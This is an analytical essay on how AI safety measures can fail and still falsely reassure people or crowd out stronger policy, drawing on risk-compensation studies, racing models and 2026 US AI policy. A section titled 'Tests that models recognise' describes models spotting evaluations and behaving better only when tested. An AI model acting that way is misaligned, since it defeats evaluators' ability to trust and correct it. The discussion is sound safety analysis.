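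Trying everything works only if somebody can quickly tell which attempts succeeded. For many safety problems nobody can, so a team has to choose among proposals before it has any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models make this kind of choice, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared. The best model, Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for another researcher. Most models did little better than guessing. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions.

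Good human judgement is scarce as well. When Baig and colleagues first collected ratings from researchers, the raters agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the raters talked in pairs and the study kept only their strongly held opinions. The 77% figure applies to pairs of projects with a wide gap in scores, which should be easier to judge. All these figures measure agreement between people, and the project experts prefer could still be the one that fails.

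But suppose the experts are right and there is time for only one of two proposals, where one would remove 4 points of risk and the other none. Someone who chooses correctly 77% of the time removes 3.1 points on average, and someone who chooses correctly 60% of the time removes 2.4. Cheaper labour doesn't close that gap if neither person can run both projects. It may even make the choice harder, because the agents will produce more proposals to sort through.

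*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that one kind of research judgement is no longer scarce. Models and human experts worked on the same eight AI research problems, and a separate agent wrote all the code, so the results depended on who chose better experiments and drew better conclusions from them. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, so it needs about 17 hours of processor time to match what the expert achieves in 40. The estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), but even the low end favours the model.

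This is compatible with *TASTE*, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, checkable results and set the problem in advance, which left out the step of choosing one. Models have trouble with open-ended proposals outside AI safety too. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. The models found the tasks and methods that a field was working on but rarely the concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing who wrote them found the biggest shortfall in expected success. AI reviewers can also be lenient. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised every proposal that experts considered sound but only 5% of the unsound ones. A tougher prompt raised the 5% to 56%, but the model then missed a quarter of the sound proposals.

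Funding can add labour more easily than it can save time. The half-hour training runs let agents try many ideas in two days, but Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each attempt took a week, five agents would need 30 weeks to make 150 attempts. Running more attempts at once would shorten the wait, but it would take more computing and give agents fewer earlier results to learn from. By the time a slow project turns out to be worthless, the team has lost months that no grant can restore, and the models the project was meant to protect against may have changed.

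*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research, so extra computing for safety must come from one of the other two. In the model's main case, taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Those figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research achieves. If the research achieved nothing, the chance would stay at 75% and customers would have lost computing for no benefit. Taking the computing from capability research instead would at least delay more powerful models, but in Gan's model the delay also exposes people to each level of danger for longer.

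People will also have to check what the agents produce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks that are hard to supervise, AI-written research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. If people spend time carefully checking a project that could never have worked, they have less time to check one that might.

Cheap agents help least with predicting collapse. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong post, suggests giving AI the tasks with a score anyone can verify, which would leave people free to decide what is worth measuring. Its examples of problems that are hard to turn into a score include whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

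## When does a measure that no longer works lead people to take more risk?

People who believe a safety measure protects them may take risks they would otherwise avoid. For example, a company that trusts its monitor might let its AI agents work with less human supervision. If the monitor has stopped catching dangerous plans and nobody has noticed, the company still faces the added risk from reduced supervision, without the monitor's protection.

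If people believe that a measure removes b percentage points of risk, and they respond by accepting a fraction k of that amount as extra risk, the extra risk is kb percentage points.

- If the measure works, it removes b and people add back kb, for a net gain of b − kb = (1 − k)b.
- If the measure has collapsed unnoticed, it removes nothing and people still add kb, for a net result of 0 − kb = −kb.

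With b = 10 and k = 0.3, a working measure lowers the risk by 7 points and a collapsed one raises it by 3. The collapsed measure has no direct effect, but people are still worse off than if nobody had adopted it. Those 3 points are *false reassurance*, the extra risk that people accept because they wrongly believe a measure protects them.

A partial collapse can have the same result. If the measure still removes 2 of the 10 points while people add 3, the risk rises by 1 point. The table shows how the outcome of a full collapse depends on k, with b still at 10.

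| k | People's response | Net gain if the measure works | Net gain if it has collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | They become a little more careful | 11 | 1 |
| 0 | They do not change | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | They use up some of the protection | 7 | −3 |
| 1 | They use up all of it | 0 | −10 |

The formula can be too optimistic because it assumes that the extra risk is equally large whether or not the measure works. Suppose floods cost a town $15 million a year on average, and a levee (a bank that holds back a river) cuts this to $5 million. People then build 60% more houses, which raises the cost to $8 million. The net gain is $7 million, so k is 0.3 as before. But if the levee has a hidden weakness and stops nothing, the yearly cost is 1.6 × $15 million = $24 million. This is $9 million more than before the levee, whereas the formula gives an increase of $3 million.

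### Drivers, cyclists and patients

Researchers call this kind of response *risk compensation*. Hedlund, who reviewed the theory in a lecture on injury prevention, said that people "use up" the additional safety. The best-known claim that k is close to 1 comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety devices by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled almost all the benefit.

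Later studies mostly disagreed. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but much larger engineering gains. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that seat belts saved fewer lives than the US government's road safety agency had estimated, but found no significant evidence of careless driving that could explain the shortfall. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* lists a successful replication from 2023, which linked the stricter type of seat belt law to 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars. That figure alone can't rule out compensation, because it excludes pedestrians killed by careless drivers.

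The evidence on bicycle helmets also points to a small k. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support the idea that helmets encourage risky behaviour, three had mixed results, and two supported it, both from the same laboratory. Many studies compared people who wear helmets with people who don't, and cautious people may be more likely to wear one. But three studies observed the same cyclists without a helmet and then with one, and none of those supported the idea either.

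One of the three, a Norwegian experiment, did find that cyclists who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it. Esmaeilikia and colleagues do not count this as risk compensation, because the theory concerns what people do when they put a helmet on. That exclusion is reasonable in a debate about helmet laws. But false reassurance depends on what people would do if they knew they had no protection. A regular wearer whose helmet had an unnoticed crack would presumably still ride at the faster speed.

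In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) gave participants laboratory tasks in which a helmet could not help them. Participants wore an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap, and the helmet group took more risks. The researchers had introduced the helmet only as a mount for the eye tracker, so participants had no obvious reason to believe it was protecting them, and their risk taking may not have been a response to a collapsed measure. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet made them think of safety unconsciously.

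Studies of health measures have found similar results. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020), an analysis in the medical journal BMJ, draws on reviews of drugs that prevent HIV infection, circumcision for the same purpose, and the vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. None of the reviews found good evidence that people took more sexual risks. People vaccinated against HPV were less likely to have unprotected sex, which would make k negative. In six randomised trials, people who wore face masks washed their hands at least as often as people without masks. According to the article, observational studies report compensation more often than randomised trials do, so some of the apparent effect may come from bias.

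Later research on face masks was less clear. Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against compensation. People kept less distance from someone in a mask in 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, but kept the same distance or more in five of six field experiments. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* describes the compensation as "at best partial", which implies a k below 1. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found from phone location data that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after an order to wear masks, and went to restaurants more often. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether the virus spread more or less as a result.

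Covid tests are a closer comparison for AI safety tests than masks are, because a test protects people only if somebody acts on the result. Millest and colleagues describe a survey of students at two American universities, in which students who took part in a testing programme went to risky events, such as large indoor gatherings, more often. The more a student believed that testing lowered their own risk, the more of these events they attended. The survey can't show that testing caused the behaviour, since students who go to many parties also have more reason to get tested. In a randomised trial of antibody tests, learning the result made no significant difference to people's precautions.

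### Building behind levees

The evidence for a large k is much stronger for levees. Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, found that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50% relative to areas without one. The effect faded over time but lasted for decades. Ding, Lin and colleagues, in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, combined records of thousands of American levees with about 70 years of land-use data. They found that after a levee was built, towns grew faster on the land behind it, and growth sped up more there than in the surrounding county.

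Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies of flood protection and similar measures. About 70% reported conclusive evidence that protection had increased risk through more building, less preparation or worse damage in rare floods. Only 5% reported that this effect was absent or reduced. These percentages probably exaggerate how common the problem is, because researchers are likely to study places where they expect to find it. In addition, 43% of the studies measured only how many people or buildings were in the protected area. Fusinato and colleagues argue that an increase in these numbers does not by itself prove that risk has risen, because residents may also prepare better.

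Researchers cannot calculate k from the increase in building alone either. A 50% rise in the *rate* of building might add only a few houses to a large town, and some of those might otherwise have gone up on equally dangerous land elsewhere. To find k, researchers would have to compare the expected damage to the additional buildings with the damage that the levee prevents.

A levee can also raise the risk to some homes even if people don't change their behaviour. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* describes a model of one levee system on the Mississippi, which prevents about $51 million of flood damage a year. For up to a third of the homes behind it, the expected damage was higher with the levee than without, because a sudden failure is so destructive. This is a reversal for those homes, separate from the risk added when people respond to the levee by building more. The two problems can add up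 when people build where a failure would do the most damage.

### What makes k large or small

We should expect k to be larger when taking more risk is profitable and other people bear much of the loss. A cyclist who rides faster gains perhaps a few minutes and bears most of the danger, but a property developer who builds behind a levee can make a lot of money and sell the houses before the next flood. Nicholas Pinter, who led the Mississippi study, said that developers and the local tax base benefit from such projects, while residents, the state and taxpayers are left with the risk and liability.

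k will also be larger if officials write the response into their rules. UC Davis notes that American flood hazard maps leave out land behind officially accredited levees. A builder who relies on the map doesn't need to feel safer or think about the levee at all. An AI company does something similar if its policy lifts restrictions on a model as soon as the model passes certain tests.

Rules can lower k too. Ding, Lin and colleagues think American laws on floodplain development may have gradually reversed the faster growth behind levees. Habits may also help. The BMJ article suggests that a person may put on a mask because of a sign at the station and clean their hands because they see sanitiser. Since neither habit depends on the other, wearing the mask gives them no reason to stop cleaning their hands. An AI company could likewise require the same security checks for every model, whatever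 its test scores.

Competition is a further reason to expect a large k in AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a game in which unsafe development was faster and paid more. Players often chose it even when the maximum private risk was 90%, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. The experiment measured willingness to take risks, not the response to a new safety measure, so it does not give a figure for k. But it suggests that a laboratory trailing its rivals will be especially tempted to offset any gain in safety by taking more risk.

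### How racing laboratories use up a safety gain

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a safety gain racing laboratories would offset by taking more risk. In the model, three laboratories are moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing to use for making its AI more capable. A laboratory that gets there sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain.

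Slowing down gives safety research more time to reduce the danger before AI reaches each new level of capability. Gan calls the reduction in danger from one more month of delay the *value of a month*. If the laboratories agreed on a common speed, they would accept another month whenever its value was at least 0.25%, which is what they lose by getting their rewards a month later. A racing laboratory would accept another month only if its value was at least 8.3%. It counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, which raises the minimum from 0.25% to 0.75%, and the better chance of winning the prize that it gets by going faster adds about 7.5 percentage points.

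If safety research becomes more productive, less danger is left for an extra month to remove, so the value of a month drops below 8.3%. Each laboratory then speeds up until the value returns to 8.3%, or until it has no more computing to move. The table shows the results.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe at the old speed | Share of computing spent on capability after the change | Risk after laboratories speed up | Part of the gain given back |
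|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75% | 50% | 75% | None |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% (the maximum) | 44% | 29% |

These figures correspond to a k between 0.26 and 0.34. They describe a real safety gain that the laboratories understand correctly. Gan does not model a laboratory that believes in a gain that never happened.

Another of Gan's results allows a rough estimate of that case. Suppose the laboratories wrongly believe that safety research has become 1.5 times as productive, so they raise their capability share from 50% to 78%. With safety research unchanged, Gan puts the risk at 79.3% when the share is 75%, so the mistake would raise the risk from 75% to slightly more than 79%. The simple formula predicts a rise of 8 points, because the laboratories' response cancels 8 points of the reduction in risk when the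 gain is real. The estimated rise is smaller partly because a probability of 75% has less room to increase.

The model is an illustration, and its k is not a measurement. Gan took the 75% risk and an 18-month race from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would choose to spend 50% of their computing on capability. If the race lasts less than about 13 months, they would not choose 50% at any strength of competition. The model also fixes the share of computing that laboratories spend on safety. A real company might respond to good news by cutting its safety budget, which would increase k, or it might keep its old pace because of pressure from customers and staff.

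Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls, a team that checks the controls, outside auditors and a board committee that oversees the results. It sets no limit on the speed of development. If the audits made safety research more productive, laboratories in the model would use up about 30% of the gain by racing faster. A binding limit on the share of computing that each laboratory spends on capability would prevent this response.

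### Tests that models recognise

Testers often study how an AI model behaves by putting it in a staged situation, such as a simulated office where it could cheat on a task without apparent consequences. They assume that the model will behave the same way in real use. If the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it, a good score shows only how it behaves in tests it recognises.

When a model recognises a test, an improvement in its results is hard to interpret, although some models may behave equally well whether or not they recognise it. Several developers' 2026 *system cards* (the reports companies publish about new models) discuss signs that a model knew it was being tested, as does an October 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. If a newer model misbehaves less but shows more of these signs, its conduct may have improved, or it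 may have become better at spotting tests. A model may also recognise a test without ever mentioning it.

Suppose a company believes its tests remove 10 points of risk by catching badly behaved models. After a model passes, the company lets it act without human approval, which adds 3 points. If the model passed only because it recognised the tests, the tests removed no risk and the company is 3 points worse off. Publishing signs that the model recognised the tests can reduce this loss. If the company reads them and concludes that the tests probably remove only 4 points, then with k still at 0.3 it accepts 1.2 points of extra risk instead of 3.

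Nobody has publicly shown that a misleading result of this kind led a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. That would take evidence of what the company would have decided if it had distrusted the test, which companies seldom publish. Mills reported debate over releases at Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that test results have not reassured everyone. False reassurance may be more likely in smaller decisions that attract less attention, such as how many permissions to give an agent inside the company.

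### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

A test that works as designed can also falsely reassure people if it measures something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to describe presenting improvements in general capability as progress on safety. A company might train a larger model, see its score rise on a "safety" benchmark, and announce that its AI has become safer.

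To find out which benchmarks allow this, Ren and colleagues gave each model a capability score based on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then checked whether models with higher scores also ranked higher on various safety benchmarks. The correlation with capability was 79% for MT-Bench, which rates conversations and which researchers had used as a test of alignment with human preferences. It was 62% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so both supposed measures of alignment were about as closely related to capability as an ordinary capability test.

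An improvement on a safety benchmark can be worthwhile even when scores correlate highly with capability. A more capable model may make fewer careless mistakes, which lowers the risk of accidents. But Ren and colleagues point out that the same model could do more harm if someone misuses it. A rising score could therefore be good evidence about accidents and still falsely reassure a regulator who is worried about weapons. A benchmark with a low correlation may also measure nothing useful.

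The models in the 2024 study included Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are several generations old, so its exact correlations may not apply to the models of 2026. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that people still easily mistake better performance for better safety, for instance when a language model gives more accurate answers. It argues that nobody can judge a model's safety without considering how people use it. It also warns that safety features can encourage riskier behaviour, citing seat belts as an example, though the studies of seat belt laws offer little support for that comparison.

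Ren and colleagues recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. This would help buyers and regulators see how much of a model's higher score they could have expected from its greater capability alone. But outsiders can make this comparison only if they can see the scores, and Gan notes that the White House accord does not require companies to publish their audit results.

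## When does one safety measure push out a better one?

A government could accept voluntary safety audits from AI companies and also pass a law that makes audits compulsory. The companies would pay for the voluntary audits, so they wouldn't use money or staff needed for the law. But if enough legislators decide that the voluntary audits make the law unnecessary, it will fail. This is *crowding out*, the loss of one measure because the existence of another lowers support for it.

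Opportunity cost, by contrast, arises when two measures need the same scarce resource. If the law fails because a committee spent the whole session on another bill, the loss is an opportunity cost. The audits crowd out the law when the committee has time for it but thinks the audits have made it unnecessary.

Suppose the weaker measure removes w points of risk, the stronger one would remove another s, and adopting the weaker one lowers the stronger one's chance of passing by q. On average, adopting the weaker measure then lowers the risk by

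w − qs.

If the weaker measure's benefit is w = 1 and the stronger one's is s = 10, the weaker measure does more harm than good once it lowers the chance of getting the stronger one (q) by more than 10 percentage points. If the weaker measure has collapsed, w is zero and any crowding out is a net loss. But a weak measure may also build support for a stronger one. In that case q is negative, and the weak measure is worth more than its direct effect.

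### A carbon tax and an easier alternative

The most direct experiments on crowding out are about climate policy. A carbon tax can cut emissions a great deal, but people dislike paying it. A much milder policy gives households renewable electricity unless they opt out. Behavioural economists call a policy like this, which steers people without forbidding anything, a *nudge*.

The economist George Loewenstein had argued for years that people might treat nudges as a substitute for taxes. In 2017 Richard Thaler, co-author of *Nudge*, remarked that the only reference anyone gave for this view was an opinion article by Loewenstein and a colleague. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) describe how that remark led them to run six studies.

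In the first study, 201 people read about the green default and a carbon tax of $40 a ton, then imagined that they were policymakers. Half could only accept or reject the tax, and 70% accepted it. The other half could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither, and only 55% adopted the tax, even though choosing the default didn't rule it out.

The table shows the main comparisons for the carbon tax. In the last three rows, everyone decided on both policies, and the columns compare those who decided on the tax first with those who decided on the default first.

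| Experiment | Tax alone or first | Default available or first | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 201 people | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Larger repeat, same description of the tax | 72% | 63% | No |
| Larger repeat, costs of the tax stressed | 46% | 38% | No |
| Green default, costs stressed | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Retirement savings default, costs stressed | 44% | 44% | No |
| Order of decisions, general public | 61% | 43% | Yes |
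| Order of decisions, public policy alumni | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Order of decisions, final experiment | 70% | 60% | No |

Support fell in every row that used the green default, though three of the falls could be chance. Members of the public who decided on both policies together also supported the tax less (45%) than those who decided on the tax first (61%). The larger, 800-person repeat found a fall of about 8 points under both descriptions of the tax, roughly half the original 15-point fall. Across the climate experiments, the effect averaged 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37), close to the 0.32 in the first experiment, so it is probably real.

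The retirement savings default had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. But it did lower support for a stronger retirement policy. When people decided on the default first, 41% supported expanding Social Security, the US public pension system, compared with 59% otherwise. Deciding on a tax first did not lower support for the default.

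Expertise did little to prevent this. The 641 alumni came from a school of public policy, and more than half had held a job that involved policy. Even those with such experience rated the defaults as more effective than the stronger policies. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein think that a cheap option gives people false hope of solving a problem without much cost, which tempts them to exaggerate what the option can do.

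The final experiment tested a remedy. Some of the people who decided on the default first also read that it would have only a small effect on total emissions. Their support for the tax was 72%, compared with 60% among people who did not read this. Their support for the default was 79%, compared with 82%. That difference was not significant, but with fewer than 200 people in each group, the true loss could be as large as 11 percentage points. Telling people that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked about as well, raising support for the carbon tax to 73%.

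These results give a rough estimate of how effective a weak measure must be to make up for the support it takes from a stronger one. If a government let one randomly chosen participant from the first experiment decide, the tax would have a 70% chance of passing without the default. With the default as an option, the tax would have a 55% chance and the default a 77% chance. The default would then have to achieve about a fifth as much as the tax (0.15 ÷ 0.77) to make up for the lost support. With the same description of the tax in the larger repeat, the figure is about a tenth. Governments don't make decisions this way, and all the choices in the experiments were hypothetical.

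### Where the effect disappears

In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues (2023) looked for crowding out in the policies people propose and the organisations they donate to. Their two experiments had 1,800 participants and covered climate change, retirement savings and public health. People who had read about policies aimed at individuals, such as awareness campaigns, were more likely to propose similar policies and to hold individuals responsible for the problem. They were also more likely to donate to an organisation that educates individuals than to one that seeks wider reforms. People who had read about taxes and mandates were less likely to do these things. The researchers call this an "attentional opportunity cost", because one kind of solution takes up attention that people could have given to another.

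Not every alternative to a carbon tax reduces support for it. In *The Role of Responsibility and Behavior Change on Support for Climate Policies*, Yagnaraman and Loewenstein tested solar geoengineering, a set of unproven technologies for cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Two studies with about 1,000 people each found that reading about it neither raised nor lowered support for a carbon tax, even when the description stressed that citizens would not have to change their behaviour. A third study, with 902 people, again found that the green default lowered support. Perhaps geoengineering seems too risky to be an easy substitute for the tax, since it could disturb rainfall and local weather, but the studies did not test that explanation.

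Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, found no crowding out in Iran or Australia. Participants rated climate measures that were mostly or entirely lifestyle changes, or mostly or entirely government policies, and then said how much they supported a range of national policies. The mix of measures made no difference to their support in any of the three samples, which totalled about 1,200 people. The result could reflect national differences, since much of the earlier work used American participants. The task was also different, because participants didn't have to decide on a tax when a painless government alternative was available, which is the situation that produced the clearest effects.

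For AI policy, this suggests that a weak measure is most likely to crowd out a stronger one when it appears to solve the same problem at little cost. Voluntary audits of dangerous models might weaken support for a law on those models, but a campaign that teaches people to spot AI-generated videos probably won't.

### When companies regulate themselves

Voluntary company rules are a closer comparison to AI safety measures than electricity defaults are. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, environmental activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. A change in activists' or officials' views can stop a law even if the public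 never hears about the voluntary programme.

But in two studies, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that news of companies changing their practices could instead raise public support for legislation, depending on people's politics. Such news might persuade people that an issue needs regulation, rather than reassure them that companies are already dealing with it, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

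The two papers may be compatible because they cover different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had already adopted, such as selling eggs from cage-free hens. Malhotra and colleagues asked about regulation stricter than the voluntary programme. A company that adopts a practice shows that the practice is affordable, which strengthens the case for requiring it of everyone but not the case for stricter rules. If the same holds for AI, voluntary audits could increase support for compulsory audits while reducing support for letting the government block dangerous models.

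Crowding out may also be temporary. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a mathematical model of companies, activists and a regulator, in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Delaying a stronger measure is less harmful than preventing it altogether, though a two-year delay would be long by the standards of AI development.

### The White House accord and the Senate bill

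American AI policy in 2026 may be a case of crowding out. In June, President Trump signed an order that lets companies give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking. Participation is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

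By September, three senators were negotiating a much stronger measure. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report on the talks between majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge that decision in court.

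Less than three weeks after the Reuters report, six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Calls for tighter guardrails were growing at the time, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

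There are reasons besides the timing to suspect crowding out. The accord deals with the same danger as the Senate bill and costs voters nothing. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which Reuters named as the American companies with the most advanced models, all signed it. This is close to the condition in which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect. A senator who was unsure about the bill could now say that the companies were already dealing with the problem.

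The other reading is that the bill would not have passed anyway. Its negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Cruz had cancelled one committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The June order had also relied on voluntary cooperation, so the accord may have continued the administration's existing policy. If the bill had no chance of passing, q is zero and the accord is worth whatever its audits achieve.

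The June order is also evidence against a strong form of crowding out, since the senators began drafting a binding arrangement when a voluntary one was already in place. The voluntary arrangement may still have slowed them down.

Not all supporters of the accord see it as a temporary substitute for law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards a standard of self-regulation. On that view, losing the Senate bill might be a benefit, so the two sides disagree about whether the bill is the better measure. The bill would also override state AI laws, so its failure would preserve some protections and lose others.

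If the accord does crowd out legislation, the carbon-tax experiments suggest an easy remedy, which is to explain the accord's limits whenever anyone promotes it. One limit is that companies can keep their audit results private. Explaining the limits is harder for another voluntary measure, a framework for testing advanced models that the White House finalised in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not released it, so outsiders couldn't explain to people how much it would do.

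### What the polls can and can't show

Most people prefer binding rules, but that does not necessarily rule out crowding out. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries to weigh different ways of regulating AI in an experiment, and found that they generally favoured public governance over self-regulation by companies.

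These results show which option people choose when they can have either, but crowding out is about what they want once the weaker option is in place. Someone who would have preferred a law may then decide that voluntary review is good enough for now.

In what looks like a direct example, the AI Policy Institute's report also found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the survey offered AI standards as an alternative. But if respondents had to pick one answer, some of that fall is automatic, because a new option can only take support from the others. The carbon-tax experiments avoided this problem by letting people choose both policies. Some respondents may also have supported a ban only because it was the one restriction on offer. If they switched because standards suit their concerns better, the fall in support for a ban is not a loss.

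### Laws that replace other laws

Sometimes a new measure explicitly removes another. In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

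When a federal bill overrides state laws, which lawyers call *preemption*, the loss of those laws is part of the bill's direct effect. It isn't crowding out in the sense used here, because the state laws would lose their force even if everybody still supported them. If the federal rules removed 4 points of risk and the state laws had removed 1, the direct effect would be 3. If the state laws had removed 5, it would be −1, which is a reversal.

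California's law has partly stopped working, and New York's will have the same weakness when it takes effect, so preempting them under the draft might not lose much protection now. The risk is greater over the full three years, because states could not fill the gap if the federal rule stopped working as quickly as a computing threshold can. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If the group is right, preemption would also stop states from doing more.

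A weaker law can displace a stronger one without preemption if legislators copy the weaker one. New York's legislators may have done this when they amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law and dropped its coverage of distilled models. They had California's text to work from, and companies that operate in both states have reason to want matching rules. But industry pressure might have removed the same provisions even if California had passed nothing.

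### Weak measures as a first step

A weak measure can create some of what a stronger one needs, which is a reason to start with one. Voluntary audits, for example, train auditors, produce evidence and show which requirements companies can meet. Legislators can then turn a working arrangement into law, which is easier than designing one from nothing.

The House draft would do some of this by writing existing federal programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. California's SB 53 has also given people something specific to improve. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI requested an extension of the law that would build on its existing definitions and reporting system.

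These are still only proposals. Either would count as a successful first step only if legislators passed the stronger rule and there was some reason to think the weaker one had helped. The House draft is also an awkward example because it would suspend state laws while strengthening federal programmes.

The design of a weak measure may affect whether it leads to a stronger one. An expiry date on a voluntary commitment brings the subject back to legislators, who might otherwise forget about it, and public results give them evidence about what went wrong. None of the experiments tested expiry dates or public results, so this is only a reasonable guess.

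### How to tell crowding out from a lost cause

Nobody can observe what the Senate would have done without the accord, but the most useful evidence for narrowing the possibilities would be a count of votes before and after it. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster. Suppose the accord persuaded four senators to drop their support. If the bill had 62 votes before, losing those four blocked it. If it had 45, it would have failed anyway, and if it had 70, it would still pass. So q is 1 in the first case and 0 in the other two.

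Senators' public explanations are weaker evidence, because a senator who never supported the bill can cite the accord as an excuse, and one whom the accord persuaded may give a different reason. Company documents could show that a firm offered voluntary audits to avoid a law, but not that the offer prevented the law.

The AI Policy Institute's report came out three months before the accord, so pollsters could repeat its questions to see whether public support has changed. They would need a comparison, because opinion can change for many reasons. If support for compulsory review of AI models fell by 10 points and support for an unrelated technology law fell by 3, the extra 7 points would be a rough estimate of the accord's effect. The retirement savings default, which left support for the carbon tax unchanged, served as a similar comparison.

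An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could randomly divide legislative staff into three equal groups and ask all of them whether they support the Senate bill. The first group would read only about the bill, the second would read about the accord first, and the third would read about both the accord and its limits first. If support was lower in the second group than in the first, but recovered in the third, the experiment would have reproduced the carbon-tax result in AI policy. If support did not differ between the groups, the accord would be unlikely to crowd out the bill by changing opinions, though party leaders might still use it as a reason not to hold a vote.

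Even if support for the better measure clearly fell, it could still pass later. If the accord fails publicly and the Senate then passes its bill, the harm is the protection lost in the meantime. A two-year delay to a law that removes 5 points of risk a year would add about 10 points of risk in total, less whatever the audits had prevented.

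## How should collapse be priced in a cost-benefit comparison?

A collapsed measure wastes the money spent on it, and it can also falsely reassure people and crowd out a better measure. To compare measures fairly, a planner needs to add all of these losses into a single total, counting each once.

### The formula

The value of a measure is

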